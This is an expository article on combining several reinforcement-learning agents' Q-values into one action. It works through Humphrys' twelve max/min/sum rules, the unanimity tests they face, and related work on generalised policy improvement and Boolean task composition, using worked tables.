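# Choosing one action for several agents: maximising, minimising and summing their values

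## Several agents, one action: the numbers each agent reports

Action selection is the problem of deciding what to do next in a system, such as an animal, robot or program, that has several goals but only one body, and so can take only one action at a time. Humphrys (1997), in the Cambridge doctoral thesis *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished this problem from the more familiar one of finding good actions for a single goal. One family of solutions gives each goal its own agent, a part of the system that gives each available action a number. A component called an arbitrator receives these numbers and applies a simple rule to them, such as taking the action with the highest number from any agent or the action with the highest total across agents. Humphrys listed twelve rules of this kind.

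### A robot with several jobs

The main test case in the thesis is a simulated house robot. In *The House Robot problem*, Humphrys describes the house as a grid of 15 by 15 squares with three entrances and two inner walls that occasionally move. People cross the house at random and drop dirt, and fires break out and spread. The robot should pick up the dirt, put out fires by moving onto them, follow strangers, stay out of the family's way, and return to its base now and then to recharge and empty its bag, which holds ten pieces of dirt. At each timestep it either moves one square in one of eight compass directions or stays where it is. If there is dirt to the north and smoke to the south, it cannot move towards both at once.

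One remedy is to rank the goals, with fire first, then people, then dirt. Humphrys wrote a range of such programs by hand, and the best scored 8.6 points per 100 timesteps on a measure that covered all the jobs. He then tried a system in which five agents each learned one job and a further component learned which agent to follow in which situation, and it scored 13.6. Humphrys concluded that good behaviour in this house means interleaving the goals, doing some of one job on the way to another. This is weak evidence against rankings in general, because he tested only hand-written rankings in one simulated house.

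Animals do not seem to follow a strict ranking either. Ladd and Simpson (2025), in *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility*, coated male fruit flies in dust and offered them food or a female. The flies typically groomed first, but they would feed if they were hungry enough, or court if a suitable female was there, and they switched between activities in short bouts without finishing one first. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave hungry and thirsty mice a food spout and a water spout, and the first lick determined which reward was delivered. The mice took long runs of one reward and then switched suddenly. When hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better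 than the needs did. So a rule based only on current hunger and thirst would mispredict the mice's choices, unless the previous choice counted as part of the current situation.

The agents here all share one body, so whether each agent gets its reward depends on the same move. Several robots in one house would pose a different problem, because one could chase dirt while another watched a stranger. Three robots with nine moves each would have 729 joint moves. Humphrys took this use of "agent" from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) and warned that "multi-agent learning" usually refers to agents in many bodies.

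The arbitrator also can't always average the actions the agents suggest. The average of a step north and a step south is standing still, which may be useless to both agents. Averaging suits some kinds of action, such as setting the speed of a motor. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, which models selection in the vertebrate brain on a robot, requires that when programs exclude one another, one at a time gets unrestricted use of the motor apparatus and the losing programs don't distort the winner's performance.

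### Where the numbers come from

Researchers used competing numbers to explain animal behaviour long before anyone tried them on robots. In the drives model, which goes back to Clark Hull's work in the 1940s, each drive has a strength and the strongest controls the animal. The model does not specify how strong each drive should be, so when Toby Tyrrell turned such models into computer programs in the early 1990s, he had to tune the strengths by hand.

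The idea of putting several complete controllers in one body came from robotics. From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks built robots in layers, each running all the way from sensing to acting, with higher layers able to override lower ones. Humphrys removed the ranking and treated the layers as equals. He took the numbers from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards how good each action is. A program with one goal and a body to itself needs those numbers only to find its best action. When several agents share the body, the numbers also measure how much each agent stands to lose if the body takes a different action from the one it prefers.

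At each timestep the world is in some state, x. For the house robot, x is what its sensors register, such as the direction of the nearest dirt, whether the bag is full, and the direction of any smoke. The body takes one action, a, which all the agents share. The world then moves to a new state, y, and each agent i receives a reward, r_i, from its own reward function. The fire agent gets 1 when the robot puts out a fire and 0 otherwise; the dirt agent gets 1 when the robot picks up dirt.

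An agent that cared only about its next reward would never cross a room to reach a fire, so each agent adds up its future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

R_i = r_i(now) + γ r_i(one step later) + γ² r_i(two steps later) + …

The discount factor, γ, is at least 0 and less than 1. Humphrys used 0.6 throughout, so a reward one step later counts for 0.6 of the same reward now, and a reward five steps later counts for less than 0.08.

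The Q-value Q_i(x,a) is the total discounted future reward that agent i expects if the body takes action a in state x. It has two parts, the reward expected at once and the discounted value of the state that follows:

Q_i(x,a) = E[r_i] + γ E[max_b Q_i(y,b)]

Here E is the expected value, used because the same action may have different results on different occasions, and max_b means that the action b taken in the new state is the best one for the agent. The formula therefore assumes that agent i will choose every later action, though in a shared body it may not.

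Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values by trial and error. The agent starts with arbitrary numbers, and after each step it moves one of them towards what has just happened:

Q_i(x,a) := (1 − α) Q_i(x,a) + α (r_i + γ max_b Q_i(y,b))

The learning rate, α, shrinks as the agent gains experience of that state and action. If an animal finds a waterhole, the value of the last step before it rises first, then the value of the step before that, and so on back along the whole path. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the true values if the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action, tries each one without limit, and lowers α at a suitable rate. Agents that recognise the same actions can all learn from the same step, each using its own reward.

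In principle, one Q-learner with a single reward function for the whole house could replace the several agents, because it would find an optimal policy given unlimited time and a full table. But the house robot has about 1.2 million states and nine actions, so the table would need 10.8 million Q-values. Humphrys used neural networks to approximate them, and his best single learner scored 6.3 points per 100 timesteps, less than the hand-written ranking. An agent with one job can ignore most of the state, as the fire agent ignores the position of the dirt. The eight agents in his later experiments needed only 1,440 stored values in total. Their rewards were also easier to write. Under an earlier reward function meant to cover everything, the robot's best policy was to jump in and out of its charging point forever.

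### Suggested actions and losses

The suggested action of agent i, written a_i, is the action with its highest Q-value in the current state. If the body takes some other action, a, the agent's loss is the difference:

loss_i(x,a) = Q_i(x,a_i) − Q_i(x,a)

Suppose a piece of dirt lies one square north of a robot, and an agent earns 1 if the robot picks it up and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.6, a step north is worth 1 to that agent. Standing still is worth 0.6, because the robot can still pick up the dirt on the next step, and a step south is worth 0.36. The losses are 0, 0.4 and 0.64. Ignoring an agent's suggestion once can therefore lose it much less than the reward at stake, as long as the reward can still be collected later.

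Humphrys uses "happiness" for an agent's Q-value for the action taken and "unhappiness" for its loss. Neither term implies feelings, and "unhappiness" can mislead because an agent can have a loss without anything bad happening. Suppose one agent expects 10 from its suggested action and 0 from any other, while a second expects 0 from its suggestion and −10 from any other. If the body takes an action that neither suggested, the first agent misses a prize and the second suffers a punishment. Each has a loss of 10, although their happiness differs by 10. The two agents are therefore interchangeable under a rule that uses losses, but not under one that uses Q-values.

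### Three agents and four actions

A small invented example is enough to separate most of the rules. Three agents, A, B and C, share a body that can take any of four actions in the current state. Their Q-values are:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Agent A suggests action 1, B suggests action 2 and C suggests action 3. To get the losses, subtract each number from the highest number in its row. For A that is 10, so its losses are 10 − 10 = 0, 10 − 4 = 6, 10 − 2 = 8 and 10 − 6 = 4. B's numbers come off 9, and C's off 2:

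| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains a zero, under the agent's own suggestion, and no loss is negative.

Action 4 has no zero in its column because no agent suggested it. It is the second choice of all three, which makes it a compromise action. In the house robot, if one agent suggests north and another suggests east, a compromise might be a step north-east. Neither agent gets its best move, but the robot may come closer to both targets. A compromise is not always a good idea, because each agent gives up something, and a body that always took second choices might finish none of its jobs.

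C's numbers are much smaller than the others'. C can lose at most 2 here, while A loses at least 4 if the body takes any action other than action 1. C may have little at stake in this state, or it may just count its rewards in larger units, so that a 2 from C means as much as a 10 from A. The table does not show which is true, and every rule that compares numbers across rows depends on the answer.

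### Agents that know only their own actions

Both tables require every agent to have a Q-value for every action, including actions it would never suggest. Humphrys describes such agents as sharing the same suite of actions. The house robot's agents all choose among the same nine moves, so the fire agent has a value for a step towards the dirt. The arbitrator can then fill in the whole table and search all four columns.

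Agents may have unshared action sets because different designers built them or because they connect to different sensors and motors. Each agent then has values only for its own actions. In the example, the arbitrator would receive three suggestions, each with a value: action 1 with 10 from A, action 2 with 9 from B, and action 3 with 2 from C. The rest of the table would be blank. A cannot work out that it would lose 6 if the body took action 2. It can only wait until the body takes action 2, observe the reward and the new state, and compare them with what it had expected from action 1. In W-learning, Humphrys' own method, agents learn their losses this way.

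An agent could also try to learn a Q-value for each foreign action. Humphrys decided against this, partly because the memory needed would grow with every new action that another agent introduced. Another difficulty is that the other agent may respond to features of the world that the first agent does not sense. The first agent would then see different actions taken in what looks like the same situation, with no visible reason. Humphrys also thought it unwise to assume that an unknown action has no effect without observing what happens.

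The losses also change when agents don't share the same sensors and actions. When an agent has a correct value for every action, no action is better for it than the one it suggests, so its loss is never negative. An agent that lacks some of the body's sensors or actions can have a negative loss, because another agent's action may serve its goal better than any it could have suggested.

Without a full table, the body usually cannot find compromise actions. It can discover that action 4 suits every agent tolerably well only by taking it, and no agent has suggested it. The body would have to try unsuggested actions in each state and remember how each agent fared under each one. Humphrys considered such a search impractical, and his methods for agents with unshared actions choose only among the suggestions.

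## The twelve combinations, and why seven of them fail

*Full list of action selection methods*, an appendix to Humphrys's thesis, lists all twelve rules that maximise or minimise over the actions and maximise, minimise or sum over the agents. Five make some sense. Of the other seven, six would have the body reject an action that all its agents wanted, and one gives no way of choosing between the agents.

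### Building the list

Each rule first reduces an action's column of numbers, which can be Q-values or losses, to the highest, the lowest or the total across the agents. It then chooses the action for which this result is highest, or the one for which it is lowest. Three ways of reducing a column, two ways of choosing an action and two kinds of number make twelve rules. No rule sums over the actions in the second step, because a total would not pick out the one action the body needs.

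For agents A, B and C, the first step gives these results:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Q-value | 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Lowest Q-value | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total of Q-values | 10 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Largest loss | 9 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Smallest loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total of losses | 11 | 8 | 14 | 9 |

Action 4, for instance, has Q-values of 6, 5 and 1, so its highest is 6, its lowest is 1 and its total is 12. Each row gives two rules: one selects the action with the highest entry, and the other selects the action with the lowest.

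In the formulas below, the operation on the right comes first. For example, max_a min_i Q_i(x,a) means finding the lowest Q-value for each action, then taking the action whose lowest value is highest. The last column gives the rule's choice in the example, with the winning number in brackets.

| Formula | Plain meaning | Humphrys' verdict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| max_a max_i Q_i(x,a) | Give some agent the highest value available (best-value rule) | Makes sense | 1 (10) |
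| max_a min_i Q_i(x,a) | Make the lowest value as high as possible (worst-value rule) | Makes sense, with problems | 3 (2) |
| max_a Σ_i Q_i(x,a) | Make the total value as high as possible (sum rule) | Makes sense | 2 (13) |
| min_a max_i Q_i(x,a) | Hold down the value of the best-off agent | No sense | 3 (3) |
| min_a min_i Q_i(x,a) | Give some agent the lowest value available | No sense | 1 or 2 (0) |
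| min_a Σ_i Q_i(x,a) | Make the total value as low as possible | No sense | 3 (7) |
| max_a max_i loss_i(x,a) | Cause the largest single loss available | No sense | 1 (9) |
| max_a min_i loss_i(x,a) | Make even the smallest loss as large as possible | No sense | 4 (1) |
| max_a Σ_i loss_i(x,a) | Make the total loss as large as possible | No sense | 3 (14) |
| min_a max_i loss_i(x,a) | Make the largest loss as small as possible (worst-loss rule) | Makes sense | 4 (4) |
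| min_a min_i loss_i(x,a) | Cause some agent the smallest loss available | Pointless | 1, 2 or 3 (0) |
| min_a Σ_i loss_i(x,a) | Make the total loss as small as possible | Makes sense | 2 (8) |

Humphrys repeated the list for arbitrators that can choose only among the agents' suggestions.

Humphrys gave little argument for most of the rejections, beyond remarking that it makes no sense to maximise unhappiness. He also gave the worst-value rule and the worst-loss rule the same name, Minimize the Worst Unhappiness, which can mislead because they choose different actions here. His summary of the thesis names four basic approaches: the best-value rule, the worst-loss rule and the two rules that use totals. It omits the worst-value rule, though he had earlier called that rule fairly sensible.

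### When every agent agrees

The choices in the example do not show which rules are bad. The rule that maximises the smallest loss takes action 4, a reasonable compromise that the worst-loss rule also takes. This agreement is not evidence that the rule is sensible. The five sensible rules between them take all four actions, so any rule, even one that chose at random, would agree with at least one of them.

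The agents in the example disagree about everything, but a bad rule is easier to spot when agents agree. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) follows earlier work by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas in listing several properties that a reasonable arbitrator should have. One is unanimity, which means that if every agent prefers an action, the arbitrator selects it.

Decision theory has a similar condition for a person who must act without knowing which state the world is in. If one decision has a better outcome than another in every possible state, the person must not choose the worse one. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, calls this strong domination and attributes it to John Milnor. Maskin applied results of this sort to groups by treating each state as an individual, and the same substitution works for agents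 in one body. Strong domination and unanimity are the same when there are only two actions, but with more actions strong domination is stricter, because it rules out any action that every agent likes less than some particular alternative, even if the agents disagree about which action is best.

Suppose the house robot is standing in a doorway. A step north would bring it closer to some dirt, a fire and a stranger, and its only other option is to stay where it is:

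| Agent | North | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 5 | 2 |
| Fire | 4 | 1 |
| Stranger | 3 | 2 |

All three agents prefer the robot to go north. Each has a loss of 0 if it does, and their losses are 3, 3 and 1 if it stays. Yet six of the twelve rules make it stay.

The particular numbers do not matter. Let g be the action that every agent strictly prefers and b the other one. Then every agent's Q-value is higher under g than under b. Every agent also has a loss of 0 under g and a positive loss under b. The six rules take b for these reasons:

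- **Maximise the largest loss:** the largest loss is 0 under g and positive under b.
- **Maximise the smallest loss:** the smallest loss is 0 under g, and under b even the smallest is positive.
- **Maximise the total loss:** the total is 0 under g and positive under b.
- **Minimise the highest Q-value:** the agent with the highest value under b has a higher one still under g, so b has the lower maximum.
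- **Minimise the lowest Q-value:** the agent with the lowest value under g has a lower one still under b, so b has the lower minimum.
- **Minimise the total Q-value:** every agent adds less to the total under b.

The remaining rules select g by the same six comparisons, because each ranks the actions by one of these quantities in the opposite direction. The best-value rule, for example, selects the action with the higher maximum, which is g.

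Adding more actions does not fix these six rules. If every agent has the same favourite action, that action's column of losses is all zeros and every other column is all positive, so no rule that maximises losses will choose it. A rule that minimises Q-values won't choose it either, because the argument above applies to the favourite paired with any other action. A body under one of these six rules would therefore never take the action all its agents most wanted, unless it had no alternative.

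The rule that maximises the smallest loss would have chosen action 4 in the example however bad it was, although the choice seemed reasonable. Action 4 was the only action that no agent suggested, so it was the only one with a smallest loss above zero. If we add a fifth action, worth 0 to each of the three agents, the losses under it are 10, 9 and 2. Its smallest loss is 2, against 1 for action 4, so the rule switches to action 5, even though all three agents prefer action 4, which is worth 6, 5 and 1 to them. The five sensible rules make the same choices as before.

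Some of the rules that pass the unanimity test fail a slightly stricter one. Maskin describes the usual admissibility condition, which rules out an action if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Suppose agent A expects 10 from either of two actions, while agent B expects 5 from the first and 0 from the second. The highest value is 10 for both actions, so the best-value rule ties and may choose the second, which is worse for B and no better for A. The worst-value and worst-loss rules can tie in a similar way. The sum rule cannot, because it includes B's 5 in the total. Failing this condition is a smaller fault than failing unanimity, and a designer can fix it by breaking ties in favour of the higher total.

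### The smallest loss is always zero

The seventh rejected rule minimises the smallest loss. It passes the unanimity test and sends the robot north in the doorway, but it fails because it barely narrows the choice of actions.

With a full table, the smallest loss is always zero, because every suggested action has zero loss for the agent that suggested it. In the example, action 1 qualifies because of A, action 2 because of B and action 3 because of C, and the rule provides no way to choose between them. Humphrys called the rule pointless because it amounts to obeying one of the agents.

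Which agent controls the body then depends on how the program breaks ties, not on the numbers the agents have learned. If the program always favours the first agent in the list, that agent controls the body permanently. If it picks at random, control may pass to a different agent at every step, regardless of how much each has at stake.

The rule does even worse when an agent is indifferent. If C expected 2 from every action, all its losses would be zero, so every column would contain a zero and the rule would accept any action, including one that A and B both hated. The rule passes the unanimity test only because the test assumes that every agent has a preference. In the house robot, an agent that watches for fires may have little preference about where the robot goes when there is no sign of fire.

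The failure is a little surprising, because the best-value rule is sensible and Humphrys calls this rule its counterpart. He forms a counterpart by replacing Q-values with losses and swapping maximums and minimums. Doing this to the worst-value rule produces the worst-loss rule, which is also sensible. But the best-value rule compares the agents' highest values, which are 10 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C. Turning values into losses sets each agent's best result to zero, which removes the differences that the best-value rule uses.

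### If the numbers were costs

The verdicts on the six Q-value rules depend on higher numbers being better. If the numbers were costs, all six verdicts would be reversed.

Suppose the entries for A, B and C were minutes until each agent's job was done. Minimising the highest number would then make sense, because it makes the longest wait as short as possible. It picks action 3, under which nobody waits more than three minutes. Minimising the total also picks action 3, with seven minutes of waiting in all. Minimising the lowest number is the equivalent of the best-value rule when lower numbers are better. It picks action 1 or action 2, either of which finishes some job at once. The original best-value formula, max_a max_i, would pick action 1 and leave A waiting ten minutes, the longest wait in the table.

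Research on where to put public facilities can minimise or maximise the same numbers, the distances from each person to a possible site. People generally want to live near a library, a park or a transit station but far from some other facilities, as *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (2025) notes. One aim in *Distributed Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2024) is to minimise the largest distance to a desirable facility, and the matching aim for an undesirable facility is to maximise the smallest distance. Both aims protect the person who would be worst off under the chosen site.

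When the numbers are costs, an agent's loss is its cost for the chosen action minus its lowest cost. If the program still subtracts each number from the highest in its row, it calculates savings compared with the agent's longest wait, which a sensible rule should maximise. A designer who combines parts from a program that counts rewards and one that counts costs could easily make this mistake and not notice it until the agents happened to agree.

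### Two sum rules that are really one

Five formulas remain, but two of them always give the same answer. The total loss under an action a is

Σ_i loss_i(x,a) = Σ_i Q_i(x,a_i) − Σ_i Q_i(x,a)

The first sum on the right adds up what each agent would expect from its own suggestion. It does not contain *a*, so it is the same for every action. The total loss is therefore a constant minus the total value, so the action that minimises the total loss also maximises the total value.

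In the example, the constant is 10 + 9 + 2 = 21. The total values of the four actions are 10, 13, 7 and 12, and subtracting each from 21 gives total losses of 11, 8, 14 and 9. Both formulas rank all four actions in the same order, 2, 4, 1, 3, and if two actions tied under one formula, they would tie under the other.

Humphrys described the two rules as "pretty much the same thing", and they are identical when the arbitrator has the full table. But he had a practical reason to keep both formulas, because agents with unshared actions can still learn about losses.

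The same proof is familiar in decision theory, where the loss is called regret, the difference between what a decision yields in some state and what the best decision for that state would have yielded. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) uses it to show that minimising expected regret is the same as maximising expected utility when the states have ordinary probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) makes the equivalent point about costs. In both cases the probabilities weight the terms of the sum. So the result also holds for a robot whose designer gives the fire agent three times the weight of the dirt agent, as long as the weights are the same for values and losses and don't vary with the action.

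Turning Q-values into losses subtracts a different amount from each agent's row. This changes every action's total by the same amount, so a rule that sums over agents still chooses the same action. But it can change which agent has the highest or lowest number for an action, so a rule that uses the maximum or minimum may choose a different one. This is why the worst-value rule chooses action 3 and the worst-loss rule chooses action 4.

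A theorem of Milnor's, which Maskin restates, concerns rules for choosing under ignorance that meet three conditions: they rank any two decisions the same way whatever other decisions are available, respect strong domination, and ignore the labels on the states. Only one such rule, the principle of insufficient reason, also makes the same choice after a fixed amount is added to the value of every decision in one state. This rule counts all states equally and takes the decision with the highest total. If we replace states with agents, the theorem implies that among rules meeting the three conditions, only the sum rule always makes the same choice from values as from losses.

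That leaves four distinct rules, and each picks a different action in the example: the best-value rule takes action 1, the sum rule action 2, the worst-value rule action 3 and the worst-loss rule action 4. They are also the standard rules for a person deciding under ignorance. *Maximin Safety* (2015) lists three of them, under the names maximax utility, maximin utility and minimax regret, and the fourth, the sum rule, is the principle of insufficient reason. The parallel is limited because a person who doesn't know the state of the world will face only one of the possible states, while agents A, B and C are all affected by the action that the body takes. For the person, a maximax decision is a gamble on the best state, but when the best-value rule picks action 1, B and C are certain to get 0.

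### What the list leaves out

Humphrys restricted the list to numbers that describe a single timestep in which the body takes one action. That excludes, for example, adding up what each agent would lose under the other agents' suggestions and obeying the agent with the largest total. B would lose 9 if the body took A's suggestion and 6 if it took C's, a total of 15. The totals for A and C are 14 and 4, so the body would obey B. But the body cannot take two actions at once, so B could not lose 15 in that timestep. One of Humphrys' own experiments ended up using such a rule in effect, because it chose the winning agent at random while the agents were learning their losses.

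He also left out products, which behave badly when a Q-value is zero or negative, and measures of how evenly an action treats the agents. One such measure adds up the squared distances of the agents' Q-values from their mean, M:

min_a Σ_i (Q_i(x,a) − M)²

Among A, B and C, this rule picks action 3, where the values are 2, 3 and 2, although that action has the lowest total of the four. Humphrys objected that equal values are no use if they are all low. The rule also fails the unanimity test. In the doorway, the values for going north are 5, 4 and 3, and the values for staying are 2, 1 and 2. The values for staying are more even, so the robot stays, although all three agents prefer going north. Minimising the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents gives the same result, because the gap is 2 for north and 1 for staying.

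The twelve combinations also leave out rules that mix two kinds of term. Tony Prescott suggested one to Humphrys that takes an agent's own gain and subtracts the losses it would cause the others. Humphrys thought only one other mixture made sense, the total value minus the total loss, and he classed it with the collective methods. This mixture is equivalent to the sum rule. The total loss is a constant minus the total value, so the mixture equals twice the total value minus that constant and ranks the actions in the same order.

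He overlooked at least one mixture that decision theorists already knew. The Hurwicz criterion, which Maskin discusses, takes a weighted average of an action's highest and lowest values:

max_a [α max_i Q_i(x,a) + (1 − α) min_i Q_i(x,a)]

With α at 1 this is the best-value rule, and with α at 0 it is the worst-value rule. It passes the unanimity test for every α in between. For A, B and C, it chooses action 3 when α is below 2/9 and action 1 when α is above it. It never chooses action 2, which the sum rule chooses, because action 1 has a higher maximum and the same minimum. A's value of 4 under action 2 lies between the two extremes, so it does not affect the result.

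## Taking the highest single value

For agents A, B and C, the best-value rule takes action 1, because A's 10 is the highest number in the table. The formula searches every cell, but most of that search is unnecessary. The highest number in the table is also the highest in its own row, and the highest number in an agent's row belongs to the action it suggests:

max_a max_i Q_i(x,a) = max_i max_a Q_i(x,a) = max_i Q_i(x,a_i)

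The arbitrator therefore compares the values that the agents attach to their own suggestions and obeys the agent with the highest. It does not need the rest of the table. The agents need not share any actions, and they need to learn only their own Q-values. Humphrys, in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, writes W for the strength with which an agent promotes its suggestion. Under this rule, W is the suggestion's Q-value, whatever the other agents want. Other authors call the rule Top-Q. It can never choose a compromise action, because the winning action is always some agent's first choice.

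Humphrys compared the rule to what economists call a Nietzschean social welfare function, a term he took from a textbook by Hal Varian. A social welfare function ranks the possible ways of dividing goods among people, and this one ranks them by the welfare of the best-off person alone. The rule would still take action 1 if B and C each got −100 from it.

### A missed opportunity

Humphrys gave a small example of what the rule can miss:

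| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 |

The rule selects action 1 because 1.1 is the highest value. Action 2 would lower the first agent's value by only 0.1 and raise the second agent's by 0.9. In the house robot, the first agent might be heading for a fire, and the second might favour a step slightly to one side to pick up some dirt. Students of animal behaviour call taking such a step opportunism. The best-value rule can't identify the opportunity because it doesn't use the first agent's value for action 2.

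A designer can try to fix this by making the second agent stronger. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive constant multiplies its Q-values by the same constant, so the agent still suggests the same actions, but a larger constant makes it win more often. If the second agent's values go up by a third, its 0.9 becomes 1.2 and the body takes action 2. Humphrys tuned his collections of agents this way, with an automated search over the constants.

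The trouble comes when the body reaches another state in which the roles are reversed:

| Agent | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Action 2 is again the better choice for the pair. Let c be the constant that multiplies the second agent's values. In the first state, the rule takes action 2 only if 0.9c is more than 1.1, so c must be above 1.22. In the second state, it takes action 2 only if 1.1c is less than 0.9, so c must be below 0.82. No constant meets both conditions. Any other rescaling that keeps the second agent's values in the same order also fails, because it would have to raise 0.9 above 1.1 and lower 1.1 below 0.9. A different constant for each state would work, but then the designer would be solving the action selection problem by hand.

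Humphrys also considered obeying the agent with the widest range, the difference between its best and worst Q-values. This works in both states above, where the ranges are 0.1 and 0.9, but it can fail when there are more actions. If a third action were worth 0 to both agents, the first agent's range in the first state would be 1.1 and the second's would still be 0.9. The first agent would win again, even though neither agent would choose the third action.

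He expected such cases to be common, but the best-value rule did well in the simulated house, scoring 15.3 points per 100 timesteps. He explained that the house contains few of them. For nearly every agent there, the best action is a move in some direction, so if two moves are almost equally good for one agent, they probably point in similar directions and are almost equally good for the others too. The second agent's 0 becomes something like 0.8, which makes both actions worth 1.9 in total, so nothing is lost by choosing the first.

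The best-value rule also works badly for agents that exist to avoid something. In one of Humphrys' examples, an agent gets −10 when a predator is visible and 0 otherwise. Its Q-values can never be above 0, so any agent that expects even a small food reward will beat it, even with a predator close by. Adding 10 to both rewards makes matters worse. With γ at 0.6, the agent would expect 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 whenever it was safe, whatever the body did, and could control the body when it had no preference about what to do.

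### Several policies for one task

All of these faults arise because each agent has its own goal. If the rows of the table described different ways to pursue the same goal, taking the maximum would be right. Suppose A, B and C are three policies (complete rules for choosing actions), and each number is the reward the body can expect on one shared task if it takes the action now and follows that policy afterwards. A's 10 under action 1 means that the body can expect 10 if it takes action 1 and then follows A. B's 0 means only that B would be a bad policy to follow after action 1, which harms no one because the body can follow A instead.

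Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a theorem about this case, which they call generalised policy improvement. Let Q^{π_i}(x,a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state x and then following policy π_i. A new policy, π, takes the action that has the highest such value under any of the old policies, and makes the comparison afresh in every state. If the values are exact, then for every state and action

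Q^π(x,a) ≥ max_i Q^{π_i}(x,a)

So the new policy does at least as well as the best of the old ones, wherever it starts. This needs a proof because the right-hand side may mix values from different policies, and so may not be the value of following any one of them.

Write H(x,a) for the right-hand side and treat it as a promise. Suppose the body takes action a, arrives in state y, and lets the new policy choose there. The new policy picks the action with the highest H(y,b), which is worth at least as much as carrying on with any of the old policies. Therefore

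E[r + γ max_b H(y,b)] ≥ H(x,a)

Following the new policy for one more step and then receiving the promised value is worth at least as much as receiving that value now. The same is true at every later step. After k steps, the promised value is discounted by γ^k, which shrinks towards zero, leaving only the reward that the new policy earns.

Taking the highest single value can improve on every old policy when different policies are best in different places. For example, a robot is in a corridor of seven squares with a piece of dirt at each end, and the task ends when it picks up either piece. One old policy always goes left and the other always goes right. With γ at 0.6 and a reward of 1, going left from the second square is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.13. From the sixth square, the values are reversed. The new policy follows the higher value and gets 1 from both squares, while each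 old policy gets 1 from only one of them. Barreto and colleagues note that the new policy is strictly better than all the old ones whenever no single old policy is best everywhere.

If the value estimates may be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). That is 5ε when γ is 0.6 and 40ε when γ is 0.95, the γ that Barreto and colleagues used in their navigation tests. Overestimates are the main danger, because a rule that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick them. Barreto and colleagues therefore had their program keep correcting the estimates of whichever policy had just given the highest value.

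*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) restates the guarantee for any reward function, as long as the same one is used to value every policy. The max-following policy in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) is similar, but it uses only one number from each policy, its value in the current state, and takes the action of the policy with the highest value. The two methods differ when the old policies are imperfect, since generalised policy improvement may take an action that none of them would have taken. Humphrys' agents always suggest the action they value most, so searching the whole table gives the same result as comparing their suggestions.

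The navigation tests also show how several goals can fit into this scheme. The world held twelve objects in three classes, and each new task gave each class a new reward between −1 and 1. For every policy, the program learned how much of each class the policy could expect to collect, with later objects discounted. It then multiplied these amounts by the new rewards and added the results to get the policy's value on the new task without learning it from scratch. Each row therefore adds the goals together, and the maximum only compares policies, whereas each row in Humphrys' table includes only one goal.

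### Maximum as OR, minimum as AND

Taking the maximum also corresponds to a logical OR. If a robot may finish by reaching the kitchen or the hall, it should head for whichever has the higher value. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea to AND, which takes the minimum, and to NOT, so that a program could learn a few tasks and solve any logical combination of them with no further learning.

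Ordinary Q-values are not enough for AND. Suppose a robot has learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares, and now has to collect a blue square. A blue circle lies one step to the west, a beige square two steps to the west, and a blue square five steps to the east. A step west has the highest Q-value for both learned tasks, so it also has the highest minimum, and the robot moves away from the blue square. This happens because each Q-value reflects only the nearest acceptable object.

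Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had the program learn a separate value for every goal, with a large penalty for finishing at a different one. If a wanted object is worth 2, an unwanted one 0, and each step costs 0.1, the values of heading for each object are:

| Object | Blue task | Square task | Maximum (OR) | Minimum (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle, 1 step | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
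| Beige square, 2 steps | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Blue square, 5 steps | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robot then heads for the object with the highest number in the relevant column, which is the blue circle for "blue or square" and the blue square for "blue and square". Even for AND, the last step is a maximum over goals, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out is generalised policy improvement. For NOT, the program adds the value when all goals are wanted to the value when none are wanted, then subtracts the value for the task.

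The proof requires that all tasks share the same states, actions and effects of actions, and that those effects are certain. The tasks may differ only in the rewards at the goals, where the run ends, and future rewards must not be discounted. For the tasks to form a full Boolean algebra, each goal must also have one of two rewards, one for wanted goals and one for unwanted goals. In a world of four rooms, a program that had learned two tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room, could solve all 16 combinations of them. With 40 goals, it had to learn 7 tasks, while an earlier method that handled only OR had to learn 40.

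Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, showed that the program doesn't need to learn even 7 tasks. Under these conditions, a goal's values depend only on whether that goal is desirable in the task. The program can learn one task in which every goal is desirable and another in which none is. For a new task, it can then copy each goal's values from the first if the goal is desirable and from the second if it isn't.

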